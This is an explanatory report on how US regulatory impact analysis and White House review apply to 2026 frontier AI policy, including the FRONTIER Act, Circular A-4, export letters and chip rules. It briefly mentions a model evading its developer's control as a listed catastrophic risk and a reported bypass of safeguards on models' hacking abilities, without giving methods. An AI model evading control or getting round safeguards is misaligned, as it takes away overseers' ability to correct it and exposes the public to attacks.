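# Cost-benefit analysis and central review of rules for frontier AI development

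## How regulatory impact analysis and central review work

A regulatory impact analysis is a study that a government agency prepares before it makes a major rule. The study describes the problem, the possible responses and the expected effects of each. Its best-known part is the cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's total expected costs to society with its total expected benefits, in money where possible. In central review, an office outside the agency then examines the draft rule and the study before the agency publishes either. In the United States federal government, that office is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president.

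American agencies have used the procedure for decades on subjects like car safety and air pollution, where they can count past crashes and hospital admissions. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is harder to analyze. Lawmakers want to regulate frontier developers (the companies that train these models) largely because of disasters that have not happened, and a rule that slows those companies down could also deprive the public of benefits that nobody has yet measured. It is an open question whether the procedure would make such rules more transparent and the officials who write them more accountable, or would mostly produce numbers with little evidence to support them.

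Regulatory impact analysis measures the costs and benefits of a rule, not those of AI itself. Harm that the rule prevents counts as a benefit, while the costs include compliance spending and the lost value of useful AI products that the rule delays or stops.

### Purposes and history

*A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis*, from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, dates the federal practice to 1975. Inflation was high and many people suspected that regulation was feeding it, so President Ford ordered agencies to write "inflation impact statements" for their major rules. President Reagan made the arrangement permanent in 1981 with Executive Order 12291. It required agencies under the president's direct control to prepare a full impact analysis, including a cost-benefit analysis, and to send major rules to OIRA, which until then had tracked government paperwork.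 President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which keeps most of its core and is still the basis of the system.

Clinton's order replaced Reagan's requirement that a rule's benefits outweigh its costs. Under Clinton's order, which OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) quotes at length, an agency needs "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". The word "justify" leaves room for effects that nobody can put a dollar value on. The agency should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits (benefits minus costs), unless a statute requires something else.

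Defenders of the procedure argue that officials choose better when they must write down the problem and compare possible solutions, and that publishing the analysis lets outsiders check and dispute it. They also argue that White House review puts the unelected officials who write rules under a president who is accountable to voters.

The aims of presidential control and analytical quality can conflict. According to the Mercatus Center account, OIRA has succeeded in giving presidents control, but it is far less clear how well it has protected the quality of analysis. Many analyses lack basic elements such as a statement of the problem or a list of alternatives, and when political goals conflict with the analysis inside OIRA, the political goals usually prevail. Cost-benefit analysis also mixes factual findings with value judgements, such as how much the welfare of future people should count,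 and agencies do not always make those judgements explicit.

### The FRONTIER Act

No federal statute on frontier AI development was in force in early December 2026, so this section uses a detailed bill as its example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they drew it from their broader Great American AI Act. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules.

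The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold measures computing power, which is only a rough proxy for danger. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by rule but could not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the bill would not cover those models until Congress acted.

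Duties rise with the size of the company, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size test, over the preceding 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a covered model | Publish a transparency report by the time of each release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register with the Under Secretary |
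| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain an independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

A safety framework here is a company's written protocol for managing catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available, or a model evading its developer's control.

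An independent verification organisation is a licensed private body that would assess whether a developer's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, whereas the yearly auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework. To get a licence, an applicant would submit its benchmarks and methods to the Under Secretary and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would send its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

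Together, these provisions cover most kinds of rule at issue for frontier AI: reporting duties, published frameworks, outside audits, security standards for model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and conditions on release. The bill adds emergency orders, which would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one at most 90, with renewals. These measures require very different analyses. A reporting duty uses staff time, which an agency can count fairly well, while an emergency order might take a product worth billions off the market.

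The bill leaves much of the detail to three rulemakings, each due within 180 days of enactment. The first would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The second would govern the licensing and oversight of verification organisations. The third would set the criteria for a "substantial" change to a model, which triggers a new transparency report, and for a "material" change to a framework, which the developer must publicly justify. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this authority "narrow". That seems right for the third rule but less so for the first two, where the Under Secretary would largely decide how demanding the regime is.

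*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only those state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends in early January 2027, so the July text may matter more as a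 template than as a potential law.

### One rule from statute to lawsuit

Suppose, all the same, that Congress passed the July text, and follow the rule on minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

The statute specifies which subjects every framework must cover, but not how strict the requirements must be. For instance, every framework must address the security of model weights. A loose rule might accept a two-paragraph description from a developer, while a strict one could require defences against state-backed hackers, which would cost much more.

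Staff at the Commerce Department would draft the rule and its impact analysis, ideally at the same time. According to the Mercatus Center's list, a complete analysis describes the problem, the outcome the agency wants, the alternative ways to get there, and the costs and benefits of each. The White House's *Circular A-4 Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a short primer for agencies, recommends considering light measures such as disclosure, and setting performance objectives where feasible instead of prescribing how companies must behave. For model weights, such a rule would specify how hard they must be to steal and let the developer choose the security measures.

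To measure anything, the staff need a baseline, their best estimate of what would happen without the rule. If a developer would publish a framework anyway, the analysts should count neither the cost nor the benefit of it. They then monetise the effects they can, that is, express them in money. For deaths they use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, and $10 million is the value. (The figures are invented to show the method.)

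Analysts compare options by net benefits, not by the ratio of benefits to costs, and the two measures can rank options differently. For example, a reporting rule that costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm has a higher ratio than a security rule that costs $100 million and prevents $200 million (3 to 1 versus 2 to 1). But the security rule has larger net benefits ($100 million versus $20 million).

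The draft then goes to OIRA. Executive Order 12866 requires the full analysis for rules that affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, and a lighter assessment for other significant rules. OIRA's staff read the draft, circulate it to other departments and White House offices, and negotiate changes. OMB has warned agencies that it may also return a rule because of defects in the analysis.

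After this first review, the agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments from anyone. The bill requires this step by citing section 553 of title 5 of the United States Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. Comments on a frontier AI rule could be unusually valuable because developers hold most of the data on costs and much of the evidence about risk, though they also have an interest in how large those costs and risks appear.

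The agency answers the significant comments, revises the rule and the analysis, and sends them to OIRA for a second review. It then publishes the final rule with its reasons. A rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 if it is a major rule, and Congress can vote to overturn it. Companies or advocacy groups may sue, and a judge can set the rule aside if the agency acted arbitrarily. Weak reasoning in the impact analysis can help prove this. Some years later, the agency may carry out a retrospective review of the rule's actual effects.

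The bill's 180-day deadline looks very tight. Executive Order 12866 gives OIRA up to 90 days for a review, or 45 if it has already reviewed the material and the facts have not changed, and recommends a comment period of at least 60 days in most cases. One full review, one short review and the comment period add up to 195 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and read the comments. OIRA can finish sooner and agencies can shorten the comment period, so meeting the deadline is possible. But a new office would have to complete three rules in the same 180 days, and the analysis is the easiest part to skimp on. Existing developers would also have little time, because their frameworks are due one year after enactment, roughly six months after the rule that defines the frameworks' minimum contents.

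### The two texts of Circular A-4

Agencies follow a manual, OMB's Circular A-4, when they write their analyses. The circular has two versions, which differ in how they treat rare disasters and distant effects. Much of the case for regulating frontier AI concerns such disasters and effects.

OMB issued the older version of Circular A-4 on 17 September 2003 (OMB 2003). In 2023, under an order from President Biden, it proposed a revision to reflect newer economics and other science (Hay and Xie 2023, *Circular A-4*), and it completed the new text on 9 November 2023. President Trump revoked Biden's order (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*) and, in another order, directed OMB to reinstate the 2003 text (White House 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*). OMB did so in a memorandum on 12 February 2025. The White House list of OMB memoranda,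 which runs to June 2026, includes no later one on the Circular. The date on the first page of a copy shows which version it is. The 2023 version explains the method well but is no longer binding.

The economists Fraas and Lutter list among the 2003 text's main innovations its requirement for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for any rule with annual benefits or costs above $1 billion. Analysts must attach probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of reporting a single best guess. An agency that cannot estimate the benefits of an AI rule may never find out that they exceed $1 billion, and so may escape the requirement when uncertainty is greatest. A formal analysis also needs probabilities that someone is willing to defend. Under deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes, the analysis may only restate one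 side's assumptions.

Under the 2003 text, agencies also assume by default that society is neutral towards risk, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. Agencies may assume otherwise if they explain why. The 2023 text gave them more room to use the certain loss that people would accept to avoid the gamble, which for a catastrophe could be much larger than the average loss. The 2003 text also recommends that agencies consider more research before they regulate when uncertainty could change the conclusion, though a 180-day statutory deadline leaves little time for it. Economists call the expected gain from learning something before a decision the value of information.

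The 2003 and 2023 texts differ less on effects that are hard to measure. When OMB announced the 2003 Circular, it promised more systematic treatment of effects that agencies cannot express in dollars, such as those on privacy and the natural environment. In 2023 OMB went further and warned that monetised net benefits can mislead when they leave out important effects. Both texts offer a fallback, which is to calculate how likely or how large a harm must be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs. OMB calls this threshold analysis, and most others call it break-even analysis. Under the 2003 text, agencies should do this when the unquantified effects are likely to be important, while the opening pages of the 2023 version only suggest it.

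The 2003 and 2023 texts differ most on discounting, which gives less weight to effects the further off they lie. The 2003 text requires estimates at 3 and 7 per cent a year. For rules with important effects on future generations, it lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate above zero, but they must keep the two standard estimates. The 2023 text replaced the two standard rates with a default of 2 per cent, and lower rates for the very long run. If a rule prevents $1 billion of damage 50 years from now, that benefit is worth about $34 million today at 7 per cent, $228 million at 3 per cent and $372 million at 2 per cent. The choice of rate therefore greatly affects any argument that rests on the long-term future, but has little effect on the estimated benefit of preventing a cyberattack next year.

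### What the bill would have officials weigh

None of the bill's nine sections requires the Under Secretary to compare a rule's costs with its benefits, though two provisions come close to requiring this.

Verification organisations must apply a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the U.S. House of Representatives text defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test weighs the benefits and risks of the model, whereas a cost-benefit analysis would weigh the benefits and costs of the rule, and the two can give different results. Suppose a model has $100 billion of expected benefits and $20 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would cut that harm to $1 billion. Read literally, the definition makes the model acceptable without the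 safeguard, because its benefits already exceed its expected harm. A cost-benefit analysis would strongly favour a rule requiring the safeguard, because it prevents $19 billion of harm for $1 billion. Under the definition, the most useful models would face the weakest demand for cheap precautions, which is probably not what the sponsors intend.

The other provision concerns the coverage thresholds. When changing one, the Under Secretary considers, among other things, the anticipated effect on the regulated companies. This consideration covers some of the costs that a cost-benefit analysis would count, but only for this narrow kind of rule.

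Any fuller comparison would therefore have to come from Executive Order 12866 and the Circular. A president can rewrite either without Congress, as the reversals of 2023 and 2025 showed. The executive order also yields to statute, so if Congress sets its own standard, as it would here for verification organisations, the agency must apply that standard whatever the net benefits. The duty to analyse applies to rules, mostly large ones. It would not cover the bill's most drastic power, the emergency order against a single developer, because such an order is not a rule.

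## Which decisions about frontier AI are analysed at all

Whether a federal decision gets an impact analysis depends first on its legal form and then on its size. In June 2026 the US government interrupted or slowed the release of two companies' most advanced models without issuing a rule, so Executive Order 12866 probably did not require an analysis of either action.

### The coverage tests

*Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), a memorandum to agencies from OIRA's acting administrator, sets out the tests most clearly. The action must first be a "regulatory action", meaning a substantive agency step that issues a rule or is likely to lead to one. Early steps count, so an agency may need OIRA's clearance even to publish a formal notice of inquiry. Guidance also counts, wherever it is published, if it has general applicability and aims to change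 how regulated parties behave. A statement has general applicability when it addresses a class of companies, such as all frontier developers. A decision about one named company normally falls outside the definition.

Several other forms of government action also fall outside the order that requires impact analysis. Executive orders are exempt because the president is not an agency, and voluntary agreements are exempt because they have no legal force and so are not rules. An act of Congress needs no impact analysis either, but the first significant rule that implements it normally does. Clark tells agencies to compare that rule with a world without the statute, so that the analysis covers the effects of both. Duties that a statute imposes directly, without an implementing rule, can still go unanalysed.

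OIRA then decides whether the action is significant. Any one of four findings is enough:

- a large economic effect, meaning $100 million or more a year, or material harm to (for instance) a sector, competition, jobs or public safety
- a serious conflict with another agency's work
- a material change to benefits, grants, user fees or loan programmes
- a novel legal or policy issue

Almost any binding rule on frontier AI would raise a novel issue, so this test is unlikely to exclude many rules. But a novel rule without the large economic effect needs only the lighter assessment. The agency's opinion of a rule's significance does not bind OIRA.

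An agency in a hurry can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and collect public comments afterwards. OIRA still reviews the rule if it is significant, though it can work faster in an emergency.

### Military, foreign affairs and export rules

Executive Order 12866 exempts rules that pertain to "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". The exemption does not cover rules on government purchasing or on the import or export of non-defence goods and services. A general rule restricting exports of commercial AI models would therefore seem to need analysis, though it might not if the government argued that a model with strong hacking abilities was a defence article. OIRA's administrator may also exempt any other category of rule.

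The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the export-control statute, exempts export controls from the main rulemaking and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency can therefore skip the public comment period for an export rule on AI but may still have to submit an analysis to OIRA.

The Administrative Procedure Act has its own foreign affairs exemption, and in March 2025 a State Department notice treated cross-border trade as covered by it. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that courts would decide how far the exemption reaches. One former official expected little immediate change for export controls, which already had their own exemption.

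### Executive Order 14215

Congress set up independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to work at some distance from the president. Before 2025, these agencies had to list their planned rules in a government-wide agenda but did not have to send them to OIRA for review. President Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended OIRA review to them, and Clark asked for full compliance by 21 April 2025.

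The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its regulation of banks. Government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those that do defence research, are also not covered. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, a 1995 statute that makes other agencies assess costly mandates, still does not apply to independent agencies, so their duty to analyse rules rests largely on an order that a later president could revoke.

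For frontier AI, the change would matter most if Congress gave the subject to an independent commission, or if the FTC used its existing powers. The change extended review to more agencies, but not to more kinds of action. OIRA would now review a significant FTC rule for all frontier developers, but if the FTC instead sued one developer and settled the case on strict conditions, nobody would have to compare the costs of those conditions with their benefits.

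### Four federal actions in 2026

| Action | Legal form | What the government published | Cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (2 June) and its testing framework (August) | Presidential order; voluntary framework | The order, but not the framework as of 10 September | The order does not ask for one |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models (12 June) | Export-licence letter to one company | Not the original letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published | Legal commentary on the letter mentions none |
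| Staggered release of GPT-5.6 (late June) | Informal request | No selection criteria for early users | Public accounts mention none |
| White House Accord (29 September) | Voluntary agreement | A one-page text | Public accounts mention none |

Officials may have weighed costs and benefits in private in any of these cases. A private analysis would not help outsiders check the decision.

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a way of testing models before release. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted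 partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence and creates no rights enforceable in court.

The White House had earlier considered a 90-day window, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. An impact analysis is meant to inform this kind of choice. A longer window gives testers more time to find dangerous abilities, but delays useful products and the repair of software flaws that the model could help find. Whoever chose 30 days presumably considered this, but the order gives no reasons for the number.

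An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Three unnamed people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) that it does not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If so, the exemption matters because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release. Open models were less capable than the best American ones at the time, so the immediate risk may have been smaller. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

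The framework is arguably a guidance document that should have gone to OIRA. It appears to be a general policy on a technical question, and the government clearly hopes it will change what developers do. But companies that volunteer are not obviously "regulated parties", and the NSA's role might bring the framework within the military exemption. Outsiders cannot resolve this without seeing the text.

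It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, which would leave gaps. The note on Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could expose a company to national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

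Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence before any foreign person could access the company's Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

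The government said it was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, citing Reuters). The trigger was reportedly a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A second letter on 26 June allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned later with tighter safeguards. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

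The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends a prompt and gets a reply never receives the model's weights or code, and that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. An Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeds the department's authority.

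Even a lawful letter of this kind would probably not be analysed, because it addresses one company. Clark notes that other substantive actions can count as regulatory actions when their effect has general applicability, and a letter that cut off users worldwide arguably had such an effect. But this is a generous reading, and it would be a surprising way for OIRA to start reviewing individual export decisions.

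The letter's economic effects were probably large enough to justify an analysis. If the two models earned $2 billion a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would have lost about $104 million in sales over the 19 days without them. Lost sales are a poor measure of the loss to society, which would be smaller if customers could switch easily to another model and larger if their own work stopped. Even a two-page analysis would have required officials to consider how Anthropic would comply. If they had known that it would shut the models down for Americans as well, they might have written a narrower letter or allowed a few days before it took effect.

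**The release of GPT-5.6.** OpenAI released this model in stages at the government's request. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed company that previewed its new models to officials and, at their request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a short-term step towards wider release. De Mooy says the restricted period lasted two weeks.

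No coverage test applies to a request, because it is neither a rule nor an order. But this request helped determine which organisations could use a major product first. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models in early August, with no published criteria for choosing them. If some of them compete with firms that were left out, the restriction harms competition, which an impact analysis would normally have to consider.

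**The White House Accord.** On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). It also sets no common auditor or test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

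The missing analysis seems least troubling here, since the companies can judge their own costs and signed voluntarily. But the accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into laws or regulations later. By then the signatories may already have their auditors and committees in place. An analysis of a later rule that used this baseline would find small costs and small benefits for those companies, and the original commitments might never be analysed. Clark's instruction to look back to a world without the statute does not cover voluntary commitments.

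On the same day, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days (by 28 November). The definition could later determine which models a rule covers.

### The dispute over secrecy and speed

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its tests, foreign intelligence services could learn which hacking techniques it looks for, and developers could train their models to pass. Pre-release reviews also give the government sensitive details about models and software flaws, which the Congressional Research Service warns attackers may target.

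Speed also matters because a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes working attack code could do damage within days, while OIRA's review alone can take 90 days. Advance notice of a restriction would also prompt foreign users to act before it took effect. They could use the model for attacks, or ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. A staggered release gives defenders a head start, which is why Anthropic had offered Mythos to selected partners in April.

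De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts most of this. She thinks pre-release security review is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she points out that export-control rules have published unclassified thresholds for decades, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. She would have the government publish:

- the kinds of capability that trigger a review
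- a maximum length for the review, with release by default when time runs out
- the criteria for early access
- yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, for how long and with what results

Developers would also get written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority.

Others object to the secrecy for different reasons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes formal licensing of AI, but Londoño (2026), writing for Cato in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, thinks the informal version may be worse, because a licensing agency at least has to give technical reasons and work within limits that Congress sets. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, more than 25 groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy favours the largest developers, because the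 White House previewed the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source ones.

The critics have a strong case on deadlines and outcomes. A foreign spy would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that a review lasts at most 30 days, and everyone notices when a popular model disappears. Thresholds are harder to publish safely. An exporter can look up the key length of its encryption product, but a developer has to test a model to learn how well it hacks, so a precise public threshold could reveal part of the test. De Mooy proposes a public screen based on computing power or broad capabilities, backed by classified tests. The screen would at least tell companies when to expect a review.

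The argument from speed justifies acting before an analysis is ready, but not skipping the analysis altogether. Nineteen days was long enough to make a rough estimate of the Anthropic restriction's costs, and officials could have published a fuller one after lifting it. For later cases, Mayer Brown suggests a more regular procedure, in which the Commerce Department could publish a control in a holding category of its export list once officials know which technical features worry them. Such a control would apply to every developer, so it would be subject to the ordinary coverage tests.

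### What coverage by legal form misses

In most fields it makes sense to analyse rules but not individual decisions. Agencies make too many decisions to analyse each one, and they usually do not need to, because each decision applies a general rule that has its own analysis. In June 2026 no such rule existed for access to frontier models. The Anthropic letter and the GPT-5.6 request did not apply a published standard for dangerous models, so in effect they were the policy.

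Commerce could interrupt a major product worldwide without an impact analysis, while a binding rule requiring the same company to file a yearly report would probably have gone to OIRA. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this disparity by requiring general rules, but its emergency orders would still not require an impact analysis.

Nothing in the public record shows that officials chose these forms to avoid analysis. The urgency of the threat and the lack of a statute on frontier AI are enough to explain the choices. But an official who can get the same result with a letter or a phone call has little reason to spend months on a rule. If the government made impact analyses more demanding without changing the requirements for the other forms, it might analyse even less of its frontier AI policy.

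## What impact analyses of AI rules have contained

Governments have written or proposed several binding AI rules since 2021. For some rules, officials compared a full set of policy options. For others, they only counted staff hours, and some rules had no impact analysis of their own.

### Reports from developers and cloud companies

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department made its most direct attempt to regulate frontier development by rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or owned very large computing clusters. Developers would have had to describe their training runs, safety tests and security for model weights.

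The main number in the proposal was a paperwork estimate, which the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to make. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year answering the government's questions. With 15 companies, this comes to about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Even at an illustrative wage of $200 an hour, the industry would have paid $1 million a year, far below the $100 million that triggers a full analysis.

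The estimate seems reasonable for the staff time it covers, but a developer would probably worry more about a leak, since the government would have held security details from every leading American AI company in one place. BIS asked for comments on data storage, the thresholds and the quarterly schedule, but it did not estimate the costs of different choices. It described the benefit in words, saying that the government would know what the most capable models could do and whether the defence industry could rely on them.

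An earlier proposal, from January 2024, would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department analysed the cloud companies' compliance costs and described the security benefits without quantifying them.

The proposal would have required identity checks on every foreign account and reports on the training of large AI models. Few customers train such models, so most of the compliance cost came from the identity checks, and the total for the whole rule is a poor guide to the cost of the AI reports. Commerce also planned to set the technical definition of a reportable model separately, so nobody could predict the number of reports with much confidence.

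President Trump revoked the executive order behind both AI reporting duties in January 2025, before Commerce had made either of them final.

### Export rules on chips and model weights

The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 was much larger. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and capped how many chips some data centre operators could receive in each country. It also added a control on advanced model weights that would have applied directly to frontier developers. The rule took effect immediately, but companies had until 15 May to comply.

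BIS used the exemption for export controls to issue the rule before inviting comments. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, complained that officials had drafted it in secret. No official estimate of the rule's costs or benefits seems to have played any part in the public debate.

An estimate would have been useful, because the rule involved a trade-off. Caps on chip sales might keep computing power away from China, but they would also cost American companies sales and might push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. The size of each effect depends mostly on how quickly Chinese companies can make good chips of their own. Analysts disagree about this, but the estimate could have been given as a range.

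In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries, again without quantifying these costs. The government thus adopted and abandoned a worldwide licensing system within four months, and outsiders could not tell whether its estimates had changed or only its priorities.

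The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened a different control in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips and their equivalents to China. OMB classed the rule as "not significant", so Executive Order 12866 did not require even the lighter assessment. BIS also prepared no regulatory flexibility analysis, which studies a rule's effects on small businesses. The law requires that analysis only when an agency must first publish a proposal.

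The "not significant" label is hard to reconcile with the amount of money involved. At an invented round price of $20,000 per chip, sales of 5,000 chips a year would reach $100 million. By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. At the same price, those chips would be worth almost $18 billion. Some of the approvals may not have depended on the new policy. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, so the rule may have had little effect on sales so far. But OMB could not have known this in January. The possible harm to security from helping Chinese developers should also have been estimated, since loosening a rule can do harm too.

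### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. To stop this, BIS issued an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies to data centres that already have the chips and later take on such customers.

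The rule also affects many other companies. It requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, subject to reporting duties. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to accept orders from some foreign designers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.

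In the summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The summary gives no dollar figure for costs or benefits. Companies may still rent computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because the bureau says these do not pose the same threat to national security.

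An analysis would have been especially useful for the definition of "significant". The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a covered model. The rule therefore restricts data centre contracts for far too little computing power to train a frontier model in any useful time.

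Such a low limit may be justified, because a developer could split its work among many data centres, or use rented chips to run a finished model instead of training one. The rule already partly addresses the splitting of work by adding together "linked" data centres that work as a unit. An impact analysis could have compared this limit with one ten times higher, and estimated how many contracts each would cover and how much training each would prevent. Morrison Foerster identify the limit and the method of adding up data centres as key issues for companies to comment on.

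The comparison would also depend on whether the earlier rentals were legal. BIS makes what Morrison Foerster call "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers. The rule is responsible for the whole loss of business if a project was legal, but it adds little cost or benefit on paper, beyond better enforcement, if existing law already banned the project. BIS had long left cloud services outside its export rules and had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That history suggests that at least some of the rentals were legal and that the rule therefore imposes real costs.

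It is unclear which officials would have done the analysis. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. A published cost-benefit comparison would have shown outsiders what the disagreement was about.

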